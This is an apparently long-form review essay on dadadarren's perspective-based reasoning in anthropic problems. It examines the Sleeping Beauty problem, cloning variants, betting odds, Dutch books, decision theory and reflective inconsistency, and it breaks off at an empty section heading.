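# dadadarren on Betting Odds, Decisions and Reflective Inconsistency in Anthropic Problems

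## The Sleeping Beauty problem and perspective-based reasoning

Anthropic reasoning deals with what people can infer from the fact that they exist, that they are a particular person, or that the present is a particular moment. Its best-known puzzle is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga brought into the literature in 2000. The mathematician Peter Winkler wrote in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy* that the problem had drawn about a hundred articles by 2017. dadadarren, who writes on the forum LessWrong, bases a less orthodox answer on an approach he calls perspective-based reasoning (PBR). It treats "I" and "now" as given facts that need no explanation and denies that either can be a random draw.

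In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each awakening, a drug erases her memory of it, so she cannot tell one awakening from the other. Beauty knows all of this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? How confident should she be once someone tells her it is Monday?

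A second version replaces the drug with cloning. While you sleep, an alien tosses a fair coin and does nothing if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the alien makes a copy of you, memories included, and puts the copy in an identical room. Neither of you can tell who is the original. The question "Am I the original?" replaces Beauty's "Is it Monday?" dadadarren regards the two versions as one problem, because the drug stops information from passing between awakenings just as separate bodies stop it from passing between the original and the copy, though not everyone in the literature agrees.

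### Three answers

Thirders hold that the probability of heads is 1/3 when Beauty wakes and 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday. Elga reached this by symmetry. The researchers could put off the toss until Monday night, so once Beauty knows it is Monday, heads and tails are equally likely. If she knew that the coin landed tails, she would have no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday, or less. So "heads and Monday", "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" all have the same probability, 1/3.

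The self-indication assumption (SIA) leads to the same place. It tells you to reason as if you were a random draw from all possible observers. Beauty treats today as a random draw from the two days, so she had a chance of 1/2 of being awake after heads and was certain to be awake after tails:

P(heads | awake) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

P(heads | awake, Monday) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2

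Lewisian halfers, named after the philosopher David Lewis, say that Beauty always knew she would wake, so waking leaves her at 1/2. Their next step fits the self-sampling assumption (SSA), on which you reason as if you were a random draw from the observers who actually exist. This awakening was sure to be Monday's after heads, and had a chance of 1/2 of being Monday's after tails:

P(heads | Monday) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

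That number is awkward if the researchers have not tossed the coin yet. Double halfers avoid it by staying at 1/2 both times, but they then have to explain what is wrong with the arithmetic above.

The choice of assumption also affects much larger conclusions. Suppose the alien makes 1,000 clones after heads, in rooms 1 to 1,000, and only ten after tails, in rooms 1 to 10. You wake up and then learn that you are in room 7. Under SSA, your probability for heads starts at 1/2 and drops to about 1%, since you were a hundred times more likely to be in room 7 after tails. Replacing room numbers with human birth ranks gives the Doomsday argument, in which your early place in history is evidence that the species will end soon. Under SIA, your probability for heads starts at about 99%, merely because you exist, and returns to 1/2 when you learn the room number. An awkward consequence of SIA is the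 "presumptuous philosopher", who declares without any experiment that a universe with vastly more observers must be the real one. PBR gives 1/2 both before and after you learn the room number, and leads to neither conclusion.

### Two perspectives, kept apart

dadadarren put the view forward in a 2018 post, *Perspective Reasoning and the Sleeping Beauty Problem*, telling readers that philosophy was not his field and that he badly needed counterarguments. The post links to a pdf with the full argument. This is almost certainly the paper by Gao (2018), *Perspective Reasoning and the Solution to the Sleeping Beauty Problem*: the titles nearly coincide, the conclusions match, and the sections that dadadarren cites by number in his replies hold what he says they hold. Shorter posts followed from 2020 on, taking in cloning, decision theory and the interpretation of quantum mechanics. The latest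 in dadadarren's LessWrong listing, as it stood in June 2026, dates from 9 August 2024.

Gao's paper opens with a thought experiment. You wake alone in a room and read on the wall that aliens have made a trillion exact copies of one human being, each in an identical room, and that you are one of them. You know which one is you in the sense that you can point to yourself and say "this is me". You need no description to do this, because you pick yourself out by the experience you are having. In another sense you don't know, because you couldn't give an outsider any feature, such as a room number, that would let them find you among the trillion.

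Both answers are correct, but they come from different ways of reasoning. From the first-person perspective, "I" is whoever is having this experience and "today" is the day it is happening. From the objective perspective, which the paper calls third-person, all the copies are alike, and so are all the days, until some feature distinguishes them. Someone who finds a note in a bottle that reads "a storm is brewing now" can't tell from it when the storm was, though the writer knew which moment "now" meant.

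PBR adds the rule that an argument must stay within one perspective from beginning to end. If I identify myself by my experience, I am not one of a pool of interchangeable people, so I can't be a random draw from one. If I reason as an outsider, there is a pool, but no one in it is "I". SSA and SIA both break the rule because they combine the first-person "I", which requires no description, with the outsider's pool, and treat that "I" as an interchangeable member of it.

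If Beauty reasons from one perspective at a time, waking gives her no new information. From the first-person perspective she learns "I am awake today", but she could never have found herself not awake. From the objective perspective she might not be awake on a given day, but "today" doesn't pick out a day, so she can say only "Beauty wakes at least once", which was certain however the coin fell. Waking would be informative only if she combined the first-person "today" with the objective doubt about being awake. Since she doesn't mix the two, her probability of heads stays at 1/2.

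Thirders have a good reply, which is to supply the missing feature. Winkler imagines a display in the bedroom that counts the days since the Chicxulub asteroid impact. Beauty reads 24,120,373,498. She can't tell which weekday that is, but she learns that she is awake on that day, which she did not know before. The philosopher Michael Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty (2008) shows how to calculate the effect. The researchers hang red paper in the room on one of the two days, chosen at random, and blue paper on the other. When Beauty sees blue, she learns that she is awake on the blue day. This has probability 1/2 after heads and 1 after tails, so her probability for heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Seeing red would have had the same effect, so her probability for heads should have been 1/3 before she opened her eyes.

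Gao answers with the example of an island where every family has two children, families with a boy fly a flag, and only boys answer the door. A third of the families with flags have two boys. You knock at a house with a flag, and the boy who opens the door tells you he is the older child. The probability that the family has two boys is still 1/3. You might raise it to 1/2 because "the older child is a boy" is twice as likely in a family with two boys. But "I'm the younger" would have justified the same change, so you should have made it before knocking, which is absurd. The calculation is right for a visitor who decided beforehand to check on the older child and might have met a girl. In the same way, an experimenter who picked the blue day in advance and found Beauty awake on it should lower the probability of heads to 1/3, but the calculation doesn't apply to Beauty, who picked no colour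 in advance.

This rules out the idea that an incidental detail is enough by itself. A thirder could still doubt that it settles the matter, because only one boy comes to the door even when there are two, while both awakenings take place after tails. The comparison holds if only Beauty's current awakening counts for her, which thirders do not accept.

The rule also implies a disagreement that many find hard to accept. In the cloning version, suppose a friend chooses one of the two rooms at random and finds you in it. One room would have been empty after heads, so she lowers her probability of heads to 1/3. You stay at 1/2 because she had an even chance of choosing your room whichever way the coin landed. Discussing it doesn't change either answer. Gao regards both as correct because your friend knows only that she has met "an occupant", while you know "it's me" and cannot pass that knowledge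 on to her.

### Why "today is Monday" has no probability

The Lewisian halfer's 2/3 credence in heads on learning that it is Monday depends on the probability that today is Monday given tails, which nearly everyone on both sides sets at 1/2. Under PBR, that probability has no value, and neither does the probability that "I am the original" after a cloning. Both are self-locating probabilities, which take the "I" or "today" from the first-person perspective and the list of candidates from the objective one. Without a value for the probability of Monday given tails, Beauty cannot make the Lewisian update, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2 when she hears that it is Monday.

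dadadarren does not say that "today is Monday" is meaningless. It is true or false, and a calendar would show which. He also allows it a probability in other set-ups. If a coin toss decides whether a drug makes you sleep through Monday, then on waking you can give "today is Monday" a probability of 1/2, because the toss decided on which day you would wake. After tails in Beauty's experiment both awakenings happen, and no process decides which of them is this one.

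*The First-Person Perspective Is Not A Random Sample* (dadadarren, 2022) gives the clearest contrast, using two cases. In the first, an incubator creates one person in each of 100 numbered rooms, and the question of how probable it is that I am in room 53 has no answer. In the second, the incubator creates 100 people and then assigns them to the rooms at random, and the probability is 1%. The second case has an answer because I already exist, identified by my own experience, when a random process assigns me to a room. No process assigns me to a room in the first case, so getting 1% there requires the added assumption that I am a random sample of the hundred people.

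dadadarren backs this up with frequencies. Imagine that every night an alien splits you down the middle and completes each half with a perfect copy of the missing one, and that every morning you check whether your left side is the old one. Your running tally has no reason to settle at 1/2 or anywhere else, whereas a tally of ordinary coin tosses would. A critic can point out that if all the copies go through this for 100 nights, about 96% of them will have tallies between 40 and 60. True, but to expect a place in that majority is to treat yourself as a typical member of the group, which is the assumption in dispute.

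benjamincosman, one of two commenters who challenged the post further, described five incubators that move step by step from one case to the other. The first draws up a random "character sheet" (a genome, say) for each room and creates that person in it. The second draws up all 100 sheets before creating anyone. The third shuffles the sheets and then creates the people in their rooms. The fourth creates the people in a waiting area, shuffles their sheets and sends them to rooms in that order. The fifth creates the people and shuffles a list of them. dadadarren answered "no value" for the first two and 1% for the last two. He said the third depends on whether a person can be identified with a sheet before existing, and he leaned towards "no value". His answers are consistent, but they imply that whether a probability exists depends on whether the shuffle happened before or after the people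 were created, which nobody in the rooms could detect.

The other commenter, Ape in the coat, objected that ignorance is enough to justify a probability of 1/2. Someone who knows a coin is biased, but not which way, says 1/2 for heads, and could say the same for "I am the original". dadadarren replied that tosses of such coins would come out even overall, and that nothing comparable exists for the "I" in a duplication. That reply will satisfy people who think a probability needs a long-run frequency, but the objection stands for those who think of probability as a degree of belief, which a person can hold about a one-off question.

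Doing without these probabilities does save double halving from a problem that Titelbaum raised in 2012. In his version, the researchers toss the original coin on Monday after Beauty's awakening and toss a second coin on Tuesday that affects nothing. Beauty wakes and asks how likely today's coin is to land heads. An ordinary double halfer gives 1/2 to "it is Monday and the first coin lands heads". If Monday and Tuesday are equally likely given tails, "it is Tuesday and the second coin lands heads" adds 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The total is 5/8, even though today's coin is fair and hasn't been tossed yet. Any positive probability for Tuesday also puts the total above 1/2. PBR doesn't assign a probability to today being Tuesday, so the probability that today's coin lands heads stays at 1/2.

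### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Most published positions are still thirder, according to Ackermans (2026) in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends the halfer answer, while *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) argues for 1/3 because waking gives Beauty relevant information. Scoring beliefs by their accuracy has not settled the question either. A LessWrong post of February 2025, *sleeping beauty an accuracy based approach*, shows that averaging accuracy over the two tails awakenings supports 1/2, while adding it up supports 1/3.

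Ackermans argues against the Lewisian position by giving Beauty a lucid dream on both mornings, whatever the coin does. In the dream, her credence in heads is 1/2, part of which goes to "heads and Tuesday". When the researchers wake her, she can rule that case out, so her credence in heads must fall below 1/2. If she considered Monday and Tuesday equally likely in the dream, it falls to 1/3. Lewisian halfers accept every method this argument uses. Ackermans says the argument does not refute double halfing, though double halfers face other problems. For example, Conitzer (2016) gives a counterexample aimed at a particular double-halfer rule for updating beliefs.

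PBR blocks the dream argument early because it assigns "heads and Tuesday" no probability that waking could eliminate. But a dreaming Beauty already has a "today" on which she may or may not wake, so she is no longer certain to find herself awake. The probability of waking given heads depends on which day it is, and PBR assigns no probability to that. So under PBR, a Beauty who dreams seems to have no probability for heads when she wakes.

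## What bets show about the probability of heads

Thirders also have an argument that doesn't depend on what "today" means. They suppose that Beauty bets on the coin, then add up her winnings to find the price at which she breaks even.

### The case for one-third odds

Suppose a bookmaker visits Beauty at every awakening and sells her a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. The awakenings feel the same to her, so she will do the same thing at each. If the price is x, she gains 1 − x after heads. After tails she buys two worthless tickets and loses 2x. Her average gain is zero when

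0.5(1 − x) − 0.5(2x) = 0

so the fair price, at which she neither gains nor loses on average, is 1/3 of a dollar. At 50 cents, the price that a probability of 1/2 seems to recommend, she makes 50 cents after heads and loses a dollar after tails, which costs her 25 cents per experiment on average. Halfers can't dispute the sum, because it uses only the fairness of the coin and the number of tickets. And in ordinary life, someone who won't pay more than 33 cents for a dollar on heads thinks heads has a probability of about 1/3.

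The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock turned this average loss into a certain one in 2004. Briggs (2009) sets out Hitchcock's bets in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*. On Sunday, Beauty takes an even bet that wins her $15 on tails and loses her $15 on heads. At each awakening she takes another that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails, which looks fair to her if she is a halfer. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10, and if it lands tails, she wins $15 but loses $10 at each of her two awakenings. Either way, she ends up losing $5. Philosophers call a set of willingly accepted bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and they often treat it as a sign that something is wrong with the beliefs behind the bets. Hitchcock's bookmaker sleeps and wakes on the same schedule as Beauty, so he never knows more than she does.

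In a newer version of the argument, Abramowitz's *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025), Beauty maximises the growth rate of her wealth instead of her average winnings. To maximise the average, she would have to stake everything at every awakening, which would bankrupt her over many experiments. Her wealth carries over through the whole series, and at each awakening she stakes a fraction b of it on tails, at even odds. One heads experiment and one tails experiment together multiply her wealth by (1 − b)(1 + b)², which is greatest when b = 1/3. The Kelly criterion, the standard formula for bets of this kind, recommends staking a third of one's wealth at even odds when the probability of winning is 2/3, so Beauty bets as though tails had a probability of 2/3.

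A commenter on *Perspective Reasoning and the Sleeping Beauty Problem* proposed a bet to challenge PBR, which assigns no probability to "today is Monday". At every awakening, the experimenter sells Beauty a ticket that pays $1 if it is Monday. He pays out once per experiment, since Monday always comes, but he sells one ticket after heads and two after tails, or 1.5 on average. He breaks even if each ticket costs 2/3 of a dollar, and 2/3 is also the probability that thirders assign to Monday.

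dadadarren replied that betting arguments contain too many assumptions, about Beauty's motive, the accounting rule and the number of bets per toss, to persuade anyone on the other side. He also said that the experimenter's view was not enough, because Beauty and an outsider can rightly disagree "even with bets involved". The first point is true, but a thirder can fairly ask which other assumptions would be better.

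### Whose money counts

Gao starts with Beauty's goal. If she wants to maximise the total held by all her copies, or all her awakenings, she should decide as if heads had a probability of 1/3, as in the calculation above. If she wants to maximise the average per copy, the two losses after tails average x, so the condition becomes 0.5(1 − x) − 0.5x = 0 and the fair price is 50 cents. Gao adds that even if Beauty is purely selfish, the price still depends on how she views people she might have been and her own non-existence. He cites Armstrong (2011), who holds that a few principles decide the variants of Sleeping Beauty once the decision problem is fully specified.

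Gao sets two conditions for a bet to reveal Beauty's own probability. Beauty must be simply self-interested, because if she cares about her copies, ethical considerations can make her choices depart from her probabilities. Her money must also follow her first-person perspective. If the alien clones her, her savings and debts must be duplicated too, and if a drug erases her memory of a period, her gains and losses from that period must also be erased.

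Under these conditions, the fair price is 50 cents. In the version where the drug is used only to separate Monday from Tuesday after tails, Monday's loss disappears along with the memory of Monday, so Beauty leaves the experiment 50 cents up after heads or 50 cents down after tails. In the cloning version, both people lose 50 cents after tails, but from separate accounts.

Some halfers reach the same price more simply, by counting only Monday's ticket and treating Tuesday's as a dummy. Gao rejects this because it treats two similar awakenings differently for no clear reason. It also fails if the alien splits a person down the middle, because neither resulting person is the obvious one to get the dummy ticket.

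With separate accounts, the two arguments against halfers also fail. In each account, Hitchcock's bets now leave Beauty $5 down after heads but $5 up after tails. In Abramowitz's set-up, the multiplier becomes (1 − b)(1 + b), which is greatest when she stakes nothing, as she should if heads and tails are equally likely.

Gao goes further and says that with separate accounts only a Beauty who stays at 1/2 can avoid a Dutch book. His paper doesn't give the bets, but some are easy to construct for the cloning version. Before the cloning, Beauty bets $15 on heads at even odds. On waking, a thirder will accept a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $10 on tails. Every account ends up $5 down, whichever way the coin fell. The thirder can avoid this loss by refusing the first bet. If debts are copied, a $15 loss after tails becomes two $15 losses, so someone who cares about both successors shouldn't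 accept that bet at even odds.

An obvious objection is that this bookkeeping assumes the answer. Removing one of the two losses after tails leaves one bet per toss, and thirders agree that 50 cents is the fair price for that bet, so the price can't be evidence for 1/2. Gao replies that ordinary bookkeeping isn't neutral either. Keeping a single total through a memory wipe, or adding up several clones' money, treats all the awakenings alike, which only an outsider has reason to do. An outsider who places his own bet on the toss is never duplicated, and he too should pay 50 cents.

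This works as a defence because it shows that the thirder has also chosen what to count, but it is much more convincing for clones than for the drug. A clone's debts belong to someone else, whereas Beauty will have one bank account on Wednesday, and the money she spent on Monday's ticket will be gone even if she has forgotten buying it. She can care about that loss without taking an outsider's perspective.

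### Repetitions inside repetitions

Gao supports the 50-cent price with an unusual way of repeating the experiment. If Beauty went through it week after week, each new run would begin after a memory wipe, and in his view the person before the wipe is not part of her first-person history. So she has to fit every repetition in before the next wipe.

dadadarren describes the timetable most fully in *Sleeping Beauty, Cloning Beauty, and Frequentist Arguments In Anthropic Paradoxes*. The first experiment lasts two days. As soon as Beauty wakes in it, she enters a second that lasts one day, then a third that lasts half a day, and so on. In theory she could complete infinitely many within the original two days. Cloning makes this easier to picture, because she just goes to sleep, wakes up, learns how the coin landed and goes to sleep again. By her own count, he says, about half the tosses land heads.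 Over 1,000 tosses at 50 cents a ticket, she would win about $250 and lose about $250.

A critic in the comments, ike, pointed out that every tails adds a copy, so after many rounds any given copy is likely to have seen tails about two-thirds of the time. Even with its own account and all its money duplicated, such a copy would have lost about 17 cents a round at the 50-cent price, so copying the money is not enough to make that price fair.

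dadadarren accepts the count. If you pick a copy at random at the end, you should expect its record to show one-third heads. If instead you pick one of the two copies after each tails and follow that one, you should expect half. He thinks neither describes Beauty, who doesn't pick anyone: she is this person, and she goes to sleep and wakes up again.

But then her expectation of equal numbers needs another justification. The natural one is that each coin is fair when she falls asleep and both successors see the same result. That gives 1/2 only if waking up leaves the probability unchanged, which thirders deny. The nested repetitions express the halfer's view as a frequency, but they don't give a thirder a new reason to accept it.

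### A bet with a friend

A friend who picks one of two rooms and finds you there gives heads a probability of 1/3, while you give it 1/2. Gao supports both numbers with frequencies. Over 1,000 of your tosses, the friend finds an occupied room about 750 times, and a third of those follow heads. You meet her in only about 500 of those cases, half of them after heads. The other 250 meetings, all after tails, are with your duplicate.

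We can extend Gao's example by adding a bet between you and your friend. Suppose she offers whomever she meets a ticket that pays $1 on heads, for 40 cents. You buy it because you think it is worth 50 cents, and she is glad to sell because she thinks it is worth 33 cents. Your duplicate reasons as you do and buys one too.

| Meetings per 1,000 of your tosses | Number | You | Duplicates | Friend |
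|---|---|---|---|---|
| After heads, with you | 250 | +$150 | – | −$150 |
| After tails, with you | 250 | −$100 | – | +$100 |
| After tails, with a duplicate | 250 | – | −$100 | +$100 |
| Total | 750 | +$50 | −$100 | +$50 |

You and your friend both gained what you expected, an average of 10 cents per meeting over your 500 meetings and just under 7 cents over her 750. The duplicates lost the $100 that the two of you gained. If their losses don't count, you were right to pay anything up to 50 cents, but if they do, you and the duplicates are $50 worse off together and none of you should have paid more than 33 cents.

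A thirder will say that the table settles the question in advance by having a column headed "You". The duplicates in the next column also thought "it's me", and in the room you can't tell which column you are in. dadadarren would answer that you don't need to. If you wonder which column you belong to, you are treating yourself as one member of a pool, and under PBR you can't do that from the first-person perspective. More bets won't change either side's mind, because both sides agree on every figure in the table.

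The figures count more strongly against PBR when a drug replaces cloning. Suppose the friend visits on one of the two days, chosen at random. After tails she always finds Beauty awake, and after heads she does so half the time. If Beauty pays 40 cents whenever they meet, she makes $150 on the heads experiments and loses $200 on the tails ones. These gains and losses all go to the same bank account, including losses from Mondays she has forgotten, so she ends up $50 poorer.

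In the comments on dadadarren's post about these disagreements, *Sleeping Beauty*, another double halfer argued that this Beauty should simply agree with her visitor. A meeting at some point in the experiment is certain after tails and has a probability of 1/2 after heads, so when it happens she should lower heads to 1/3. With cloning there really are two people, and the disagreement can stand. dadadarren objected that Beauty observes only "I see my friend today", which has a probability of 1/2 however the coin fell. He then asked what she should think if she didn't know which method the experimenters used. Taking the drug and duplication to be equally likely after tails, his opponent calculated 40%:

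(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2) = 0.4

How much Beauty loses depends on how the experimenters produce the second awakening, because a drugged Beauty bears both losses and a cloned one doesn't. So it seems less odd that the probability of heads should depend on it too.

### The same odds from different probabilities

Halfers can answer the original argument without special money by refusing to pay more than 33 cents and denying that this price measures how probable they think heads is. Yamada gives an everyday parallel in *Beauty, Odds, and Credence*. If the government refunded half of every losing stake, you could reasonably pay $1 for a ticket that returns only $1.50 if a fair coin lands heads, because you would stand to gain or lose 50 cents. Nobody would conclude that you think heads has a probability of 2/3. Beauty is in the opposite position because the experiment doubles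 her loss after tails.

Ape in the coat generalises the point in *Beauty and the Bets*. Expected value is probability multiplied by utility, and a bet tests only the product. For a ticket at every awakening, the thirder solves 1/3 × (1 − x) = 2/3 × x and the halfer solves 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 × 2x, so both get a break-even price of 1/3. If only one ticket counts per experiment, both get 1/2, since the halfer drops the factor of two and the thirder halves the loss after tails because one of the two awakenings no longer matters.

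Ape in the coat still thinks the halfer's division is better. Suppose Beauty bets on heads at even odds on Sunday, to be settled on Wednesday. A thirder wakes up believing that tails is twice as likely as heads, so she should apparently pay a small fee to cancel, but then she would lose the fee in every experiment. She avoids this by counting the tails loss at half its value while she is in the experiment, so the utility of an old bet changes each time she wakes. A commenter replied that thirders only need to know how the bet pays out. That seems right about money, since the thirder makes the same choices as the halfer. Her accounting is more complicated, but the objection doesn't show that it is wrong.

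Why should a halfer count two lost tickets when she is buying only one? The answer depends on how she makes decisions. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells her to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, and buying this ticket doesn't cause her to buy the other. Evidential decision theory tells her to choose the act that would be the best news. If she buys now, she can be practically certain that after tails she also buys at the other awakening, because she will be in the same state of mind there. The two theories give these fair prices for a $1 ticket on heads at every awakening:

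| Probability of heads on waking | CDT: count this ticket | Evidential: count both |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer, 1/2 | 50 cents | 33 cents |
| Thirder, 1/3 | 33 cents | 20 cents |

Briggs proves that anyone who bets at the 33-cent odds is safe from Dutch books, and that anyone with either of the other two combinations of credence and decision theory is not. Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. On that account, we can't use bets to determine the probability of heads until we know which decision theory is right.

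Yamada thinks bets can show a little more, and that they favour double halfers. A thirder needs CDT to get from 20 cents to 33. But the arguments that showed 33 cents to be the right price added up losses from separate awakenings, neither of which caused the other. A thirder who relies on CDT has to call those losses irrelevant, so she can't use them against halfers. Lewisian halfers would overpay for a different ticket, which the bookmaker sells only after telling Beauty that it is Monday. There is one such ticket per toss, so it should cost 50 cents, but they would pay 67 because they give heads a probability of 2/3. Double halfers who count both losses price the first ticket at 33 cents and the second at 50.

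This is a better defence of 1/2 than erasing Monday's money, because it works with the money people actually have. PBR can use it, but not with the simple self-interest that Gao requires. A Beauty who follows CDT and cares only about the person having this experience has no reason to count the other ticket. She will pay up to 50 cents, and at that price she will lose an average of 25 cents per experiment if the bookmaker keeps ordinary accounts. She will refuse to pay more than 33 cents only if she cares about the total across both awakenings or treats her choice as evidence of what she chooses at the other awakening.

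## How a duplicated person should decide

When Beauty bets on the coin, she can find the right price once she knows whose gains and losses to count. dadadarren thinks duplication can also produce choices for which a selfish person has no right answer. In his example, the alien splits you down the middle overnight, and you wake up as either L, who has yesterday's left side, or R, who has yesterday's right side. Someone then offers you money for guessing whether you are L.

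### A guess with no right answer

dadadarren holds that if you care only about your own money, no strategy for this guess is better than any other, because "I am L" has no probability. You can still validly calculate which rule would earn the pair the most if both copies followed it. But to conclude that this rule is also best for you, you would have to assume that you are a random draw from the pair.

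In October 2023 dadadarren turned this into a general objection to arguments that derive self-locating probabilities from decisions. The premise of such an argument is that people in my situation would do best as a group if they all acted as though "I am among the first 90% of humans" had a certain probability. The conclusion is that this is the right probability for me. dadadarren replies that a probability about me should guide choices in my own interest, and that the argument tacitly substitutes the group's interest. My decision doesn't change what the others do or receive, so their winnings don't measure how well I chose for myself.

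benjamincosman, the commenter who devised the five incubators, challenged this with two games. In the first, the alien has split you once, and you get $1,000 for a correct "I am L" or $999 for a correct "I am not L". In the second, it has split you twice, so that there are four copies called LL, LR, RL and RR, and the same sums go to a correct "I am LR" or "I am not LR". benjamincosman would say "I am L" in the first game, because that earns an average of $500 per copy against $499.50. In the second he would say "I am not LR", which earns $749.25 against $250. He called the fractions in these sums probabilities, but didn't mind if dadadarren preferred another word. What he wanted to know was what dadadarren would actually say.

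dadadarren answered that he would always make the positive guess, "I am L" and then "I am LR", because it saves energy, and that this was as good as any other answer. If all four copies have this habit, they collect $1,000 between them in the second game when they could have had $2,997. dadadarren doesn't dispute that. He thinks the larger total attracts us because evolution has made us care about people who resemble us, so that we favour our copies over whoever is paying out. benjamincosman granted that another aim can creep in like this when the original one gives no guidance, and that his games were less useful than he had hoped.

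He also gave an argument that doesn't depend on the details of PBR. Suppose everyone on the site, including dadadarren, would make the same moves in a real game, using the same arithmetic. Then those moves must be correct in some reasonable sense, and a theory that implies otherwise either redefines "correct" or contains a mistake. dadadarren's answer, "I am LR", contradicts the premise, although a guess in a hypothetical game has no stakes. His evolutionary explanation is weaker than it looks, because someone who detested the other three copies and wanted them to go home poor would surely still say "I am not LR", and her reason couldn't be concern for the copies.

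Another commenter, xepo, supported dadadarren by asking what you would tell a copy who had guessed L a hundred times and been R every time. benjamincosman pointed out that you could ask the same about someone who had lost a hundred bets on a fair coin. dadadarren thinks the cases differ because losing a hundred tosses would be a freak event, whereas turning out to have been L every night so far, or R every night, is "just who I am" and not improbable.

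### When a coin toss restores the answer

benjamincosman then changed the first game slightly. The experimenter has built two machines that look the same. One pays $1,000 if you press "I am L" and nothing otherwise, and the other pays $999 if you press "I am not L" and nothing otherwise. He puts the first in front of L and the second in front of R, so this is still the original game, and dadadarren still says that it has no correct answer. But before you press anything, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the machines. It lands tails, and he leaves them where they are. Does "I am L" now become the right button?

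dadadarren said yes. You have an even chance of facing either machine, and one of them pays a dollar more. benjamincosman found it bizarre that a toss which moved nothing could create a correct answer, and suspected a flaw in the theory.

The toss does matter, though. Without it, pressing "I am L" is worth $1,000 to L and nothing to R, so its value depends on who you are. With the toss, L and R each had an even chance of getting the better machine, so that button is worth $500 to either of them and the other button is worth $499.50. You no longer need to know who you are to compare the buttons, so someone who rejects self-locating probabilities can consistently treat the two cases differently.

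But in the original game, you could also toss a coin of your own and say "I am L" on heads and "I am not L" on tails. You can then expect $500 if you are L and $499.50 if you are R. dadadarren accepts that a coin keeps its ordinary probabilities after a split, so PBR allows this calculation. A selfish person who wants to be protected whether they are L or R therefore has a good reason to toss. dadadarren could rightly reply that selfishness doesn't require caution, but it is too strong to say that there is no way to reason about the guess.

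The same coin guarantees at least $499.50 in the second game, and would still do so with a million copies, only one of them LR. Under PBR, a selfish copy has no reason to consider how many other copies there are. Even with a million copies, "I am LR" would be as good a guess as "I am not LR", and I find no argument in the exchange that makes this easier to believe.

The five incubators are harder for PBR to handle than the machines are. By dadadarren's answers, a ticket that pays $100 if you are in room 53 is worth $1 in the last incubator but has no correct price in the first.

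But the first incubator already involves chance, because it generates every occupant's genome by the same random process. A genome that occurs exactly once was therefore equally likely to be in any of the hundred rooms. An occupant who reads their own genome, and knows that nobody else has it, could assign a 1% probability to being in any given room from that alone. PBR would presumably forbid this inference because it uses an outsider's description to locate "me", yet PBR allows the same 1% for an occupant who first spent a moment in the waiting area.

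### Choosing on behalf of future selves

The commenter avturchin doubted that PBR leaves any room for planning before a split, even though there is only one of you then. If "I" is only whoever is having this experience, no future person is me, and I have nobody to plan for. I could instead count everyone who will remember being me, but then I have taken an outsider's view.

dadadarren replied that all those who will look back on the present me as their past are my future selves, but that no probability says which of them will be "the real me". If a choice affects them all in the same way, I should do whatever is best for them. If their interests conflict, as they do when L and R will have to guess who they are, no choice is rational on selfish grounds. So you can sensibly pay off a debt before both successors inherit it. But if one successor will see red and the other green, you have no reason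 to expect either colour with a probability of 50%.

avturchin had an example that makes this scepticism more attractive. A black box takes in one person and puts out ten, the original and nine copies. If the box makes every copy from the original, you might expect to be each of the ten with a probability of 0.1. If it makes the second copy from the first, the third from the second and so on, halving at each step seems natural, which gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The ten people who come out are the same either way. dadadarren welcomed this as a problem for his opponents but went further, since he would assign no probabilities even to someone who knew exactly how the box worked.

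The rule about conflicting interests is much harder to accept when the stakes are high. Suppose the box will make ten of you, and you must choose whether one or nine of them will wake up in agony. Under the rule, selfishness gives no guidance, because some successors do better under one option and some under the other. dadadarren can say that you should spare the nine out of ordinary decency, but most people would think they also had a strong selfish reason to do so.

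In *Which Anaesthetic To Choose?* (October 2023), dadadarren gives his own example of how one person's interests at different times can conflict. You are about to have a major operation. Drug A paralyses you and stops you forming long-term memories, but you will be awake and feel everything. Drug B paralyses you and makes you unconscious. Your insurance covers A, while B costs you a dollar. Beforehand, B is the obvious choice. Afterwards, dadadarren argued, you would wish you had taken A, since you would be in the same condition and a dollar richer. He thought you should ignore this regret, even though you can foresee it. He concluded that reflective inconsistency, in which you adopt a plan knowing that your later reasoning will reject it, may not be the defect people usually take it for.

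Most readers said they would feel no regret. One wrote "Drug B without regret", and another compared theCHOICE to choosing between a painful and a painless execution drug, where nobody thinks the pain stops mattering because the prisoner won't remember it. dadadarren admitted he hadn't expected this to be the majority opinion. He had assumed that once the memory was gone, the patient would have no experience left to care about.

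That assumption also lay behind Gao's condition that a drug which erases Beauty's memory of a day should erase her losses from it. The replies suggest that people regard events in a period they have forgotten as having happened to them. The example also fits poorly with dadadarren's own rule. Under drug A, the patient on the table and the patient in the recovery room both remember being the person who chose the drug, and amnesia separates them just as it separates Beauty's two awakenings. The patient on the table would give almost anything for B, while the patient in the recovery room would rather have the dollar. If conflicting interests leave no rational selfish choice, B shouldn't be the obvious choice. It is obvious because we weigh the agony against the dollar, and we could weigh the interests of ten copies in the same way.

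dadadarren called a post of August 2024 *"Which Future Mind is Me?" Is a Question of Values*. If the title is right, someone facing duplication doesn't have to discover which successor they will be, but they do have to decide how much to care about each of them. That would explain why B is obvious. It also makes it less clear what "selfish" means before a split.

### The absent-minded driver

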